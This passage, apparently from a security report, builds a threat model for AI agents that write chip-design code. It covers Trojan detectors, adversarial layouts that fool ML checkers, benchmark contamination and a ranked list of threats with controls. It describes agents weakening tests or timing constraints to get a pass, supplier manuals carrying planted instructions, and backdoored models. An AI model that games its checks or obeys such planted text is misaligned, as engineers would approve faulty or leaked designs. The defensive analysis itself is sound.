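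The detector may also have learned partly to recognise GPT-4.1's style, because GPT-4.1 had processed all the malicious modules and none of the clean ones. Xiao and colleagues removed suspicious comments and names but did not include harmless edits by GPT-4.1 for comparison. This is a particular problem for AI design tools, because a language model may have written all the code they produce, clean or not.

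When classifying individual lines, the detector had an F1 score of 0.96 for clean lines and up to 0.89 for malicious ones. Both figures can be right only if roughly a quarter of the lines belonged to Trojans, and a careful attacker would add far fewer. A detector can therefore recognise fairly conspicuous Trojans of a kind it has been trained on, which is useful but not a substitute for a reference.

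Detectors built on explicit rules have a similar limit. LoRD, from *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), has a separate rule for each known group of Trojans, so a new kind may not match any rule. Knechtel and colleagues also describe automated systems that altered Trojans until a detector no longer flagged them.

### Inputs made to mislead an AI checker

If the checker is itself an AI model, an attacker may be able to mislead it without corrupting its training. Researchers first showed this for design tools by using malicious layouts to mislead soundly trained hotspot detectors, which find layout patterns likely to print badly. Liu and colleagues later studied poisoned training data for such detectors in *Bias Busters*.

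*Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a supplier who sells a finished block with a poor layout to a buyer who checks it quickly with a neural network. To hide a hotspot, the supplier adds a few small shapes of a kind that normally help nearby features print. The shapes obey the design rules and on average cover at most 0.5% of the area. The supplier tries different positions and keeps the ones that most reduce the network's estimate that a hotspot is present.

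This worked against the simpler of two networks for 99.7% of the hotspots that network had originally recognised. An attacker who could only submit layouts and read the network's output did just as well, but took about six minutes per layout instead of nine seconds. The success rates against the larger network were 86% and 93%, respectively.

Some of the added shapes accidentally removed the hotspot they were meant to hide. When Liu and colleagues simulated the altered layouts, 77% to 87% of those that had misled a network still contained a hotspot. For the simpler network, the attack with full access therefore hid a real hotspot in about 84% of cases. Even without an attack, this network recognised only 72% of hotspots, so it would have been unwise to use it as the last check before manufacture.

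The researchers then retrained the simpler network on the misleading layouts, labelled correctly by simulation. After two rounds, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 37.2%, and the network lost no accuracy. An attacker who can try several layouts would still have a good chance of succeeding.

*The Dark Side* (2022) repeats the hotspot attack and extends the idea to networks that predict whether a tool can route the wires. Holtz and Cheng (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, tested a similar attack under a stricter condition. A router first divides the layout into tiles and plans which tiles each wire will cross. Holtz and Cheng moved 1% of the gates but kept each one inside its tile, so the plan could not change. The predicted congestion still fell by almost 90%. After the predictor was trained on such examples, the same attack hardly changed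 its estimate, and it was only slightly less accurate on ordinary layouts.

These attacks do limited harm if a conventional tool repeats the analysis later. A router will run into the congestion that the predictor missed, and a full simulation of the printing process will find the hotspot. The company loses time but doesn't manufacture a bad chip. The danger grows if the company skips the slow calculation, which is tempting because it saves money and the fast model is usually right.

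### What can a human reviewer add?

Human review is the only check in the table that compares the design directly with what the engineers want. An experienced engineer may find it odd that an adder contains a comparison with a 64-bit constant, even if no test or property covers that comparison. Review works best on short RTL code with a clear purpose, and works badly on netlists or when an agent revises thousands of lines overnight.

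Engineers at the "approval checkpoints" that Thiruvengadam describes may not read the code. They probably look mainly at reports from simulation, formal verification and timing analysis, so their approval would have the same weaknesses as those checks. If an agent has weakened the tests, an engineer may approve a design based on a clean report from tests that no longer check the right things.

A company could use an AI reviewer to select the code that people should read. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that such reviewers "rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct RTL". If there were too many false alarms, engineers would learn to ignore them. The low rate of missed bugs is also weak evidence that the reviewers would catch Trojans. The main test set contains 97 real failures by language models and 17 bugs that engineers inserted by hand. Every one of these designs fails its simulation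 tests, whereas a design with a well-made Trojan would pass.

### Are benchmark scores evidence that a tool is sound?

Choosing a model that does well on standard tests may not help a buyer avoid some of these difficulties, partly because the model may have seen the answers. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in 12 language models, using the VerilogEval and RTLLM benchmarks. One method asks for the same circuit many times and treats very similar answers as a sign of memorisation. The other measures the probability the model gives to the least likely words.

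For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both methods marked at least 97% of the problems as contaminated. The two methods often disagreed about other models. On RTLLM, the rates for LLaMA 2 were 24% by one method and 84% by the other, and for CodeQwen 1.5 they were 78% and 10%.

The figures near 100% probably overstate how much the models had memorised. GPT-3.5 solved only 37% of the VerilogEval problems, so it can't have been reciting the answers to nearly all of them. A capable model may also give similar answers with high probability because it has learned the usual way to write a counter or an adder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the method and that good tests for contamination in hardware code don't yet exist.

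Contamination can still change the results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, then asked it for an 8-bit adder. The fine-tuned model produced the same chain of eight one-bit adders as the benchmark's solution, while the original model failed to pass the carry from one bit to the next. The fine-tuned model's answer was right, but the benchmark can't show whether it could design an adder it hadn't seen. Ghorab and colleagues try to reduce this problem by adding newly published designs to their benchmark and dropping older ones when necessary.

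Even an uncontaminated benchmark score would be weak evidence that a model is secure, since the backdoored models in *RTL-Breaker* scored nearly as well as the clean one. The heavily poisoned models in *RTLGuard* had suspiciously low scores, but someone selling such a model could deliberately train it on the benchmark problems to raise its score. A private set of test designs would prevent this, though it would not reveal the backdoor.

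### Which harms do the checks contain?

The objection from verification is right about some harms and irrelevant to others.

| Harm | Do checks on the design contain it? | On what condition, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan added during synthesis or layout | Mostly | A trusted tool compares the final files with trusted RTL code |
| Wrong result from an arithmetic circuit | Mostly | Someone other than the model states the correct result |
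| Trojan in AI-written control logic | Partly | A test, property or reviewer happens to cover it |
| Needlessly slow circuit | Partly | Timing analysis reports a missed target, but not a circuit that could have been faster |
| Misled predictor | Mostly, after some delay | A conventional tool repeats the analysis |
| Weakened test or timing constraint | No | The check uses the altered file |
| Leaked design | No | The harm occurs even if the circuit is correct |
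| Break-in to the design network | No | The attacker's target is the computer, not the circuit |

A compromised model can do harm outside the design files, contrary to what the strong form of the argument assumed. An agent that sends confidential RTL code to an outside server can still return a perfect adder, and no check on the adder will reveal the leak. Checks on the design would also miss a malicious model file that gives an attacker access to a design server. The company would need to watch its network traffic and limit what the tool may open and run.

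An intruder who can alter the equivalence checker, its reference files or its reports can also turn a failure into a pass. So even the harms marked "mostly" in the table are contained only if neither the AI tool nor anyone who takes control of it can write to the programs and files used to check its work.

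## What would a threat model of one such tool contain?

An agent's risks depend on where its model runs and which files it can change, so a design house has to write the threat model for its own installation. The example here uses an invented company and invented ratings. The company needs an arithmetic unit that four processors will share. The unit contains a 64-bit adder and an arbiter, the circuit that selects which processor may use the adder next. An agent has to turn the English specification into RTL code that passes simulation and meets its speed target in synthesis. Synopsys's product page describes a similar agent that interprets a specification, writes the RTL code and the tests, and works on the failures until the tests cover enough of the design.

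### Components and data flows

The agent program runs on a compute cluster shared with the company's other projects. An engineer gives it the specification, and it searches a retrieval store for related material. The store holds the company's older RTL code, skill files, suppliers' manuals and a collection of public Verilog. The agent sends the specification and the retrieved passages to a language model on the provider's computers, and the model returns either code or a request to run a tool. A connector passes each request to the simulator or the synthesis tool, and the resulting log goes back to the model. The synthesis tool also reads the factory's gate library and a file of timing constraints.

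Another firm's agent writes the tests. It runs on that firm's servers, receives the specification and the unit's interface, and returns a test program. The main agent revises its RTL code until the tests pass and the timing report shows no violations. An engineer then approves the code for the project's repository.

The threat model assumes that the factory is honest and that a trusted equivalence checker will later compare the netlist with the RTL code. It also assumes that the agent starts with all of the engineer's permissions, including internet access and the right to edit tests and constraints. The company wants to know which of those permissions it should take away.

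### Trust boundaries

Data or commands cross a trust boundary when

- outside documents and code enter the retrieval store
- design material goes to the model provider, and code or tool requests come back
- the connector turns the model's requests into commands
- jobs from different projects share the cluster's machines and storage
- the specification goes to the test-writing firm, and a test program comes back
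- the agent submits finished code to the repository
- vendors deliver updates

A connector needs more detail than a single line on a diagram. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides a connector's attack surface into the tool's descriptions and outputs, the communication channel, the server behind it, and the combination of several tools in one workflow. The last is easy to miss. In the example, the agent is allowed to read the company's older code and to send text to the test-writing firm. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let one project's code leave the company.

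The list omits the most important boundary, the one between the engineer's request and the supplier's manual, because no program enforces it. Both reach the model in the same input. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing generative AI, has analysts mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" between data ingestion and the model's answer. The term suits this case because the model will usually treat the manual as reference material but will sometimes follow instructions in it.

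### Assets and adversaries

The obvious assets are the correctness of the new RTL code and the secrecy of the company's older code. The suppliers' blocks and the factory's library belong to other companies, which probably restrict who may see them. The tests, constraints and reports are also assets, because anyone who can change them can make a bad design look good. The company also has to protect the passwords the agent uses and the records of each run, and to keep enough computing time and tool licences available for its other projects.

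| Adversary | Access in this installation | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Outside publisher of code | Public Verilog in the store, perhaps the model's training data | Put a flaw into many companies' designs |
| Supplier of design IP | Manuals and files that the company loads itself | Hide a weakness in its block, or learn about the customer's design |
| Model provider | Every request and answer | Keep or reuse the customer's data |
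| Tool vendor | The agent program, connector, design tools and updates | Weaken a competitor's chip |
| Maker of the test-writing agent | The specification, the interface and the tests | Obtain more of the design |
| Insider | The store, the cluster and the project files | Theft or sabotage |
| State | Whatever it can force one of the others to hand over or change | Backdoors and secrets |
| The agent itself | Everything the engineer can reach | A clean report on its task |

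The list includes the agent as an untrusted component with an insider's access. A nation-state rarely adds an entry point, but it can make an honest supplier or vendor act dishonestly.

Lists of adversaries from chip security don't help much here. Li's *Threat Modeling for SoC Security Design* reproduces nine adversary models that Intel uses. Eight describe people who attack a finished system, for instance through its software, its network connection or physical access. Only the "authorized adversary", who may have access to design facilities, would reach the tools in this example.

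### What existing frameworks supply

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for software, is the easiest way to start. Its name stands for six kinds of threat, and an analyst looks for each of them at every boundary:

- Spoofing: a false connector has almost the same name as the real one.
- Tampering: someone edits the timing constraints.
- Repudiation: nobody can establish whether the engineer or the agent made the edit.
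- Information disclosure: RTL code reaches an outside firm.
- Denial of service: the agent's jobs occupy every simulator licence.
- Elevation of privilege: a supplier's text directs an agent that has the engineer's permissions.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies these categories to agents with connectors. It treats the language model and the program that runs it as separate components, which is worth copying. The categories can overlap without harm. Hasan and colleagues, for example, put the missing permission check in Nvidia's accelerator under three of them.

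STRIDE is less useful when nobody breaks a rule. A supplier who writes a false sentence in its own manual hasn't tampered with anything, and the company loaded the manual on purpose. An analyst who has already thought of this threat can file it under STRIDE, as *MCP-38* does with all 38 of its threats, but the categories are little help in thinking of it. *STRIDE-AI* adapts the definitions to AI, so that tampering includes contaminated training data and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second change fits this example badly because the engineer is honest and the supplier gains the engineer's permissions.

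An attack tree shows how threats combine. The attacker's goal, such as "a faulty arbiter goes to manufacture", is at the top, and the conditions for reaching it are below. Here a flaw must enter the RTL code and the checks must miss it. The flaw could come from a bad example in the store, a backdoored model or an insider. The checks could miss it because the tests are poor or someone weakened them. The tree shows that protecting the test files hinders several attackers at once. But it contains only the branches someone has thought of, and a tree for the whole installation would be unreadable. Li recommends attack trees for particular high-risk scenarios.

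MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, a companion to its ATT&CK catalogue for computer networks. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) says that frameworks of this kind describe concrete actions, such as opening a file, and don't natively capture attacks on a model's reasoning. That seems overstated for ATLAS, which has an entry for prompt injection. But ATLAS covers only the AI system, so an analyst at a chip company has to work out what a successful injection would do to a constraint file.

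In 2025 the US standards institute NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is most useful for separating poisoned training data from misleading inputs, because the two need different defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses similar labels. It describes the attacker in an indirect prompt injection as an outsider who does not know the model's internals and wants to corrupt the agent's actions, using text that may work once or repeatedly. This description fits the supplier quite well, except that the company asked for the supplier's file.

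OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a top ten list of security risks for agents that comes closest to such a threat model. The first risk is goal hijacking, and the list also includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents. But it covers every kind of agent, so it doesn't account for a design house having perhaps one chance to find a flaw before manufacture.

Guidance for semiconductors mostly models threats to the chip. Li describes IEEE P3164, a draft standard that lets a supplier deliver security information with a circuit block in one structured file. The file records the block's assets, the ports through which someone could affect or observe them, known weaknesses and ways to exploit them. Li includes manipulated design tools among the supply-chain threats, but the format describes circuits, not tools. The file would still help here, because the agent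 could turn the listed weaknesses into tests. It would also give the agent another supplier text to read, and a false instruction would look natural in its optional "Recommendation" field, which holds advice such as configuration settings.

MITRE's *CAPEC-537*, the entry on infiltrating a hardware development environment, recommends checking downloads, running antivirus software, avoiding untrusted sources and training staff to recognise phishing. A company could follow all of these recommendations and still load the supplier's misleading manual.

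### Ranking twelve threats

The ranking rule multiplies three ratings, made before the company adds any controls:

score = ease × harm × escape

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | The attacker must corrupt a major vendor or provider | The attack needs a trusted position, or a bug in a particular program | A published or delivered file is enough, or there is no attacker |
| Harm | The company loses time | A confidential design leaks | Faulty chips may reach customers, or an attacker controls a design machine |
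| Escape | The usual checks would catch it | The usual checks might catch it | The usual checks would not notice |

The highest possible score is 27. The numbers only put threats in order, so an 18 isn't twice as bad as a 9.

Strength of evidence breaks ties but does not enter the score, because otherwise an attack that nobody had studied would look safe. "Observed" means that it happened without anyone staging an attack, "tested" means that researchers staged it, and "argued" means neither. Published success rates don't enter the score either. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) cites attack success above 90% and detection of only 25% to 35%, in a sentence that covers prompt injection, leaks and undetected flaws together. A rate like this measures how often an attack works after it has reached the tool, but the company also needs to know how easily it gets there.

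| Threat | Entry point | Access needed | Evidence | Consequence | Main control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent weakens a test or constraint to get a pass | Test and constraint files | Its normal permissions | Observed in analog design and software | Faulty design passes | Independent checker | 3×3×3 = 27 |
| Supplier's text leads the agent to do the same | Retrieval store | Delivery of a manual or code | Tested on general coding agents, with other payloads | Faulty design passes | Human approval of exceptions | 3×3×3 = 27 |
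| Design file exploits a bug in a design tool | Simulator or synthesis tool | Delivery of a file, and a suitable bug | Tested on open-source design tools | Attacker controls a cluster machine | Isolated runs | 2×3×3 = 18 |
| Planted text makes the agent send out RTL code | Document or tool description | Delivery of the text | Tested on general agents | Design leaks | Limits on destinations and content | 3×2×3 = 18 |
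| Agent copies flawed public Verilog | Retrieval store | Publication of code the company collects | Tested for software | Faulty control logic | Source records | 3×3×2 = 18 |
| Insider alters a skill file | Retrieval store | A staff account | Tested briefly on two models | Checks stop covering a flaw | Second person reviews changes | 2×3×3 = 18 |
| Model provider keeps or exposes requests | Requests to the model | The provider's normal access | Observed at an AI service | Design leaks | Sending less, or a local model | 2×2×3 = 12 |
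| Update makes the outside agent's tests miss a flaw | Test programs | Control of that agent | Argued | Faulty control logic | Pinned version, hidden tests | 2×3×2 = 12 |
| Another cluster user changes the run's files | Shared storage | A cluster account | Argued | Faulty RTL code | Separate accounts and storage | 2×3×2 = 12 |
| Corrupted verification tool hides a failure | Vendor's update | Control of the vendor's release | Tested on an open-source tool | Faulty design passes | Another vendor's tool | 1×3×3 = 9 |
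| Hosted model contains a backdoor | Training data or weights | Influence over training, and a trigger in the request | Tested on small open models | Trojan in the RTL code | Tests from a different model | 1×3×2 = 6 |
| Agent uses up licences or computing time | Connector | Its normal permissions | Argued | Delays | Quotas | 3×1×1 = 3 |

The two top-ranked threats require neither a break-in nor a corrupt vendor. An attack by a state through a tool vendor ranks much lower, mainly because it is hard to arrange. A maker of military chips could reasonably give this attack a 3 for ease, reasoning that a determined state has the means, which would raise its score to 27.

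Changing where the model comes from can reverse the ranking of two threats. With a hosted model, exposure by the provider scores 12 and a backdoor scores 6. If the company is worried about exposure, it might instead run a fine-tuned model published by a stranger on its own machines. No requests would leave the company, so the exposure would disappear. But the stranger controlled the training, which raises the backdoor's ease from 1 to 3 and its score to 18. A cautious analyst might rate its ease at 2, because someone still has to type the trigger, but the backdoor would still score 12 and rank above exposure. A local model from a developer that the company has good reason to trust would avoid most of this problem.

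### What the controls do, and what they cost

Zang and colleagues recommend countering Trojans in AI-written code with intent analysis, anomaly detection and code sanitisation. These methods inspect the model's output, whereas most of the controls in the table limit what the agent can do, so they also work against leaks.

**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access that its current task requires. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, a system that sets tool access separately for each step. In the example, the agent could read manuals while planning, write RTL code while designing, and never write to the constraint file. Li and Kim kept the schematic and the process data away from their model. An agent that writes RTL code must see that code, but it doesn't need to see the factory's gate library, because the synthesis tool can read the library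 locally and return only a timing summary.

Narrow permissions reduce the agent's autonomy, since it will sometimes stop because it lacks a permission it legitimately needs. Someone also has to maintain the rules. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that narrow permissions don't stop planted text from steering an agent towards harm within its permissions. For example, planted text can still lead an agent with permission to write only RTL code to write a bad arbiter.

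*Twin Agent* (2026) takes the idea further by using two agents. One explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to the other, which has the permissions to act. This greatly reduced successful injections in three sets of tests, including software repair, while preserving much of the original agent's usefulness. Allowing longer hints makes the system more useful but less secure. The defence has no formal guarantee, and in chip design even a short hint can be harmful, such as a false claim that "this path can be ignored in timing analysis".

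**Isolated runs** give each job a temporary machine or container that can access only its own project's files and a short list of network addresses. If a malicious design file takes over the simulator, the attacker can reach only that project, and only until the job ends. Isolation also protects the run from other users of the cluster. It is never complete, because the job still has to contact a licence server and the model provider, and setting up tools and large libraries for every run takes time. Many connectors would have to change to run this way. *MCP-38* cites a report by the software company Docker that 33% of tools allow unrestricted network access.

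**Signed models and data records** help the company establish what it is using. The publisher of a model file computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a private key, so the company can detect any later change. With a hosted model, the company never receives the file and has to rely on the version name that the provider reports. The company can also record the source, date and fingerprint of every document in the retrieval store, so that it can remove everything from a supplier it no longer trusts. Radanliev (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, has published software that generates such records for AI systems. The software's agents follow fixed rules inside a restricted environment, which is a sensible precaution for programs that keep the records. Extending the records to prompts and to tools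 that an agent finds while running is an open problem, according to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). Keeping the records accurate takes staff time, and even an accurate record does not show whether a manual is misleading.

**Pinned versions** stop components from changing unnoticed. *AgentBound* (2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a connector behaves well until the user trusts it, and its maker then adds malicious instructions to a tool's description. The company can store a fingerprint of the approved description and refuse to start the connector if the description changes. It can do the same for skill files and design tools. It can't inspect an agent that runs on someone else's servers, so for the test-writing agent it needs either a contract that fixes the version or a copy to run itself. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to test and approve each update promptly. If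 the pinned component is a hosted model, the provider may retire it.

**Logs** should let an investigator work out why an exception is in the constraint file. They need to include the specification, the retrieved passages, the model's version and settings, every tool request and output, and every approval. The agent must not be able to edit them. *Securing Agentic AI* warns that a model's reasoning is opaque and that gaps in logging are common, but argues that agents can record their actions more completely than people do. Preeth Chengappa of Microsoft tells Semiconductor Engineering that a company should validate everything an agent does before deploying it, and store its exchanges of information for checking. Those exchanges contain much of the confidential design, so an attacker could steal it from the logs.

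**An independent checker** deals with the highest-scoring threat, and Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes one way to build it. Before the agent starts, the company fixes an acceptance contract:

Γ = (R, A, P, M, U)

R is the set of requirements, such as a correct sum and a turn for every waiting processor. A is the set of permitted assumptions about the design's surroundings, for example that a processor keeps its request active until the arbiter responds. P is the set of implementation constraints, including clock speed. M lists the checks the design must pass and the methods for each, and U specifies who may approve what. The agent can submit RTL code and read the results, but only the owner can change the contract, and each change creates a new version that needs separate approval. The agent could therefore propose a timing exception but not add one.

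Wang also separates three properties of a test result. It is valid if it satisfies the requirement, fresh if it applies to the current design, and authentic if it came from an authorised run. If the agent has edited the arbiter since yesterday's simulation, the result may be authentic and may have been valid, but it is no longer fresh. Liu and colleagues make a related point about files passed between tools, where version records determine whether a check applies to the file that arrived.

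This scheme would be stronger against the threats in the table if the company kept some tests hidden from the agent and the outside firm weren't the only author of the tests. *TPAD* (2015) used a similar separation against malicious conventional tools. It put a checking circuit on the chip to detect Trojans and synthesised this circuit separately from the main one, so that no tool could access both and alter them to match.

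The independent checker probably needs more resources than any other control. Wang lists simulator queues, licences and reviewers' time as limits, and warns that an agent can produce more versions of a design than the company can check. Reusing earlier results saves some checking, but only if the company knows everything each result depends on. Wang gives no measurements from real chip projects.

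**Human approval** works only if people don't have to give it too often. *MCP-38* lists approval fatigue as a threat, because people who get frequent requests learn to agree without reading, and an attacker can hide an important request among routine ones. The agent in *PDAGENT-BENCH* needed 53 tool interactions on average. If an engineer spent two minutes approving each one, that would take almost two hours. It would be better to ask for approval only when the agent proposes a timing exception, wants to send design material to a new destination, or submits the final RTL code. The request should show the source of the agent's claim so that the engineer can question it. For example, it could read "According to the supplier's manual, this signal rarely changes" instead of just "Add exception?"

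### What vendors say they provide

In its press release for the Autopilot platform, Synopsys promises to protect customers' and partners' design IP through "architecture flexibility, access controls, encryption, and runtime guardrails". The release doesn't explain what the guardrails block, or whether the access controls apply to each step, each agent or each user, and it cites no outside test of these protections. The customers quoted in it discuss productivity and faster development, not security. The platform accepts third-party models and agents, so its protections will partly depend on components that Synopsys doesn't make.

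In July, Synopsys (2026) said its verification agent uses Nvidia's OpenShell, which an Nvidia executive calls a "secure runtime" in the Autopilot release. A runtime that confines the agent's actions would be the right place to enforce network limits, but a buyer would need to see which restrictions OpenShell imposes.

Synopsys is more specific about its general security. One copy of Synopsys' *Security Commitments* says that the company encrypts customer data in storage and in transit, uses software to separate customers' data, scans for vulnerabilities daily and aims to begin assessing critical alerts within five minutes. These measures should help against an intruder in its cloud service, but they don't help much against a misleading manual, because the agent has permission to read it. Another excerpt says that Synopsys creates or updates a threat model for each major new release. A customer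 could reasonably ask to see the one for AgentEngineer and check whether it covers hostile documents.

### Who can act on each threat

The design house can do something about every threat in the table, but for several of them only the vendor or the provider can remove the cause.

| Threat | Design house | Tool vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent weakens a check, alone or because of a supplier's text | Owns the acceptance files and approves exceptions | Ships the agent without write access to those files | Trains the model to resist planted instructions |
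| Design file attacks a tool | Isolates each run | Fixes the bug | No role |
| Planted text causes a leak | Limits where the agent can send text | Filters outgoing calls | Trains the model to resist |
| Bad public example or altered skill file | Controls additions to the store | Signs the examples it supplies | Little |
| Provider exposes requests | Sends less or runs a local model | Lets customers choose the model and its location | Restricts access and deletes data |
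| Outside agent's tests get worse | Fixes the version and adds its own tests | Checks third-party agents on its platform | Little |
| Another cluster user changes files | Separates projects | Supports separate accounts | No role |
| Corrupted verification tool | Repeats important checks with another vendor's tool | Protects and signs its releases | No role |
| Backdoored model | Uses a different model for tests | Tests the model before building on it | Screens training data and protects the weights |
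| Agent uses up licences | Sets quotas | Enforces them in the connector | Little |

The maker of the test-writing agent has duties too, such as announcing updates and deleting specifications after use.

Responsibility is less clear when two companies supply one product. Synopsys (2026) announced GPT-Synopsys as part of a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, which will host the model. If a design leaks, the customer may struggle to find out whether the model, the connector or the tool caused it. The contract should therefore specify which company keeps which logs, how quickly the customer can get them, and who must report an incident.

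### The remaining risk

The company can rate the threats again once it makes the acceptance files read-only for the agent, isolates every run, restricts outgoing text, removes public Verilog from the store and has a second person review changes to skill files. An agent that weakens a test on its own would then fail the independent check, so that threat's escape rating falls to 1 and its score falls from 27 to 9. A malicious design file may still expose one project, but it no longer gives the attacker lasting access to the cluster, so its score falls from 18 to 12. Exposure by the model provider stays at 12 unless the agent can work with less design material.

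The score for the supplier's false statement falls only from 27 to 18, so it is now clearly the worst threat. The agent can't add the timing exception itself, but the engineer may approve it because the supplier ought to know its own block. If the claim is that the adder's output rarely changes, the engineer can count the changes in simulation. If the claim is about the inside of an encrypted block, the company may have no practical way to check it. The company could then reject the exception and accept a slower or larger circuit, demand a guarantee from the supplier, or put up with the risk.

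A named person should make that decision and record the reason. The company needs to repeat the analysis when it adds a supplier, gives the agent a new permission or changes the model. The provider of a hosted model may change it without asking.
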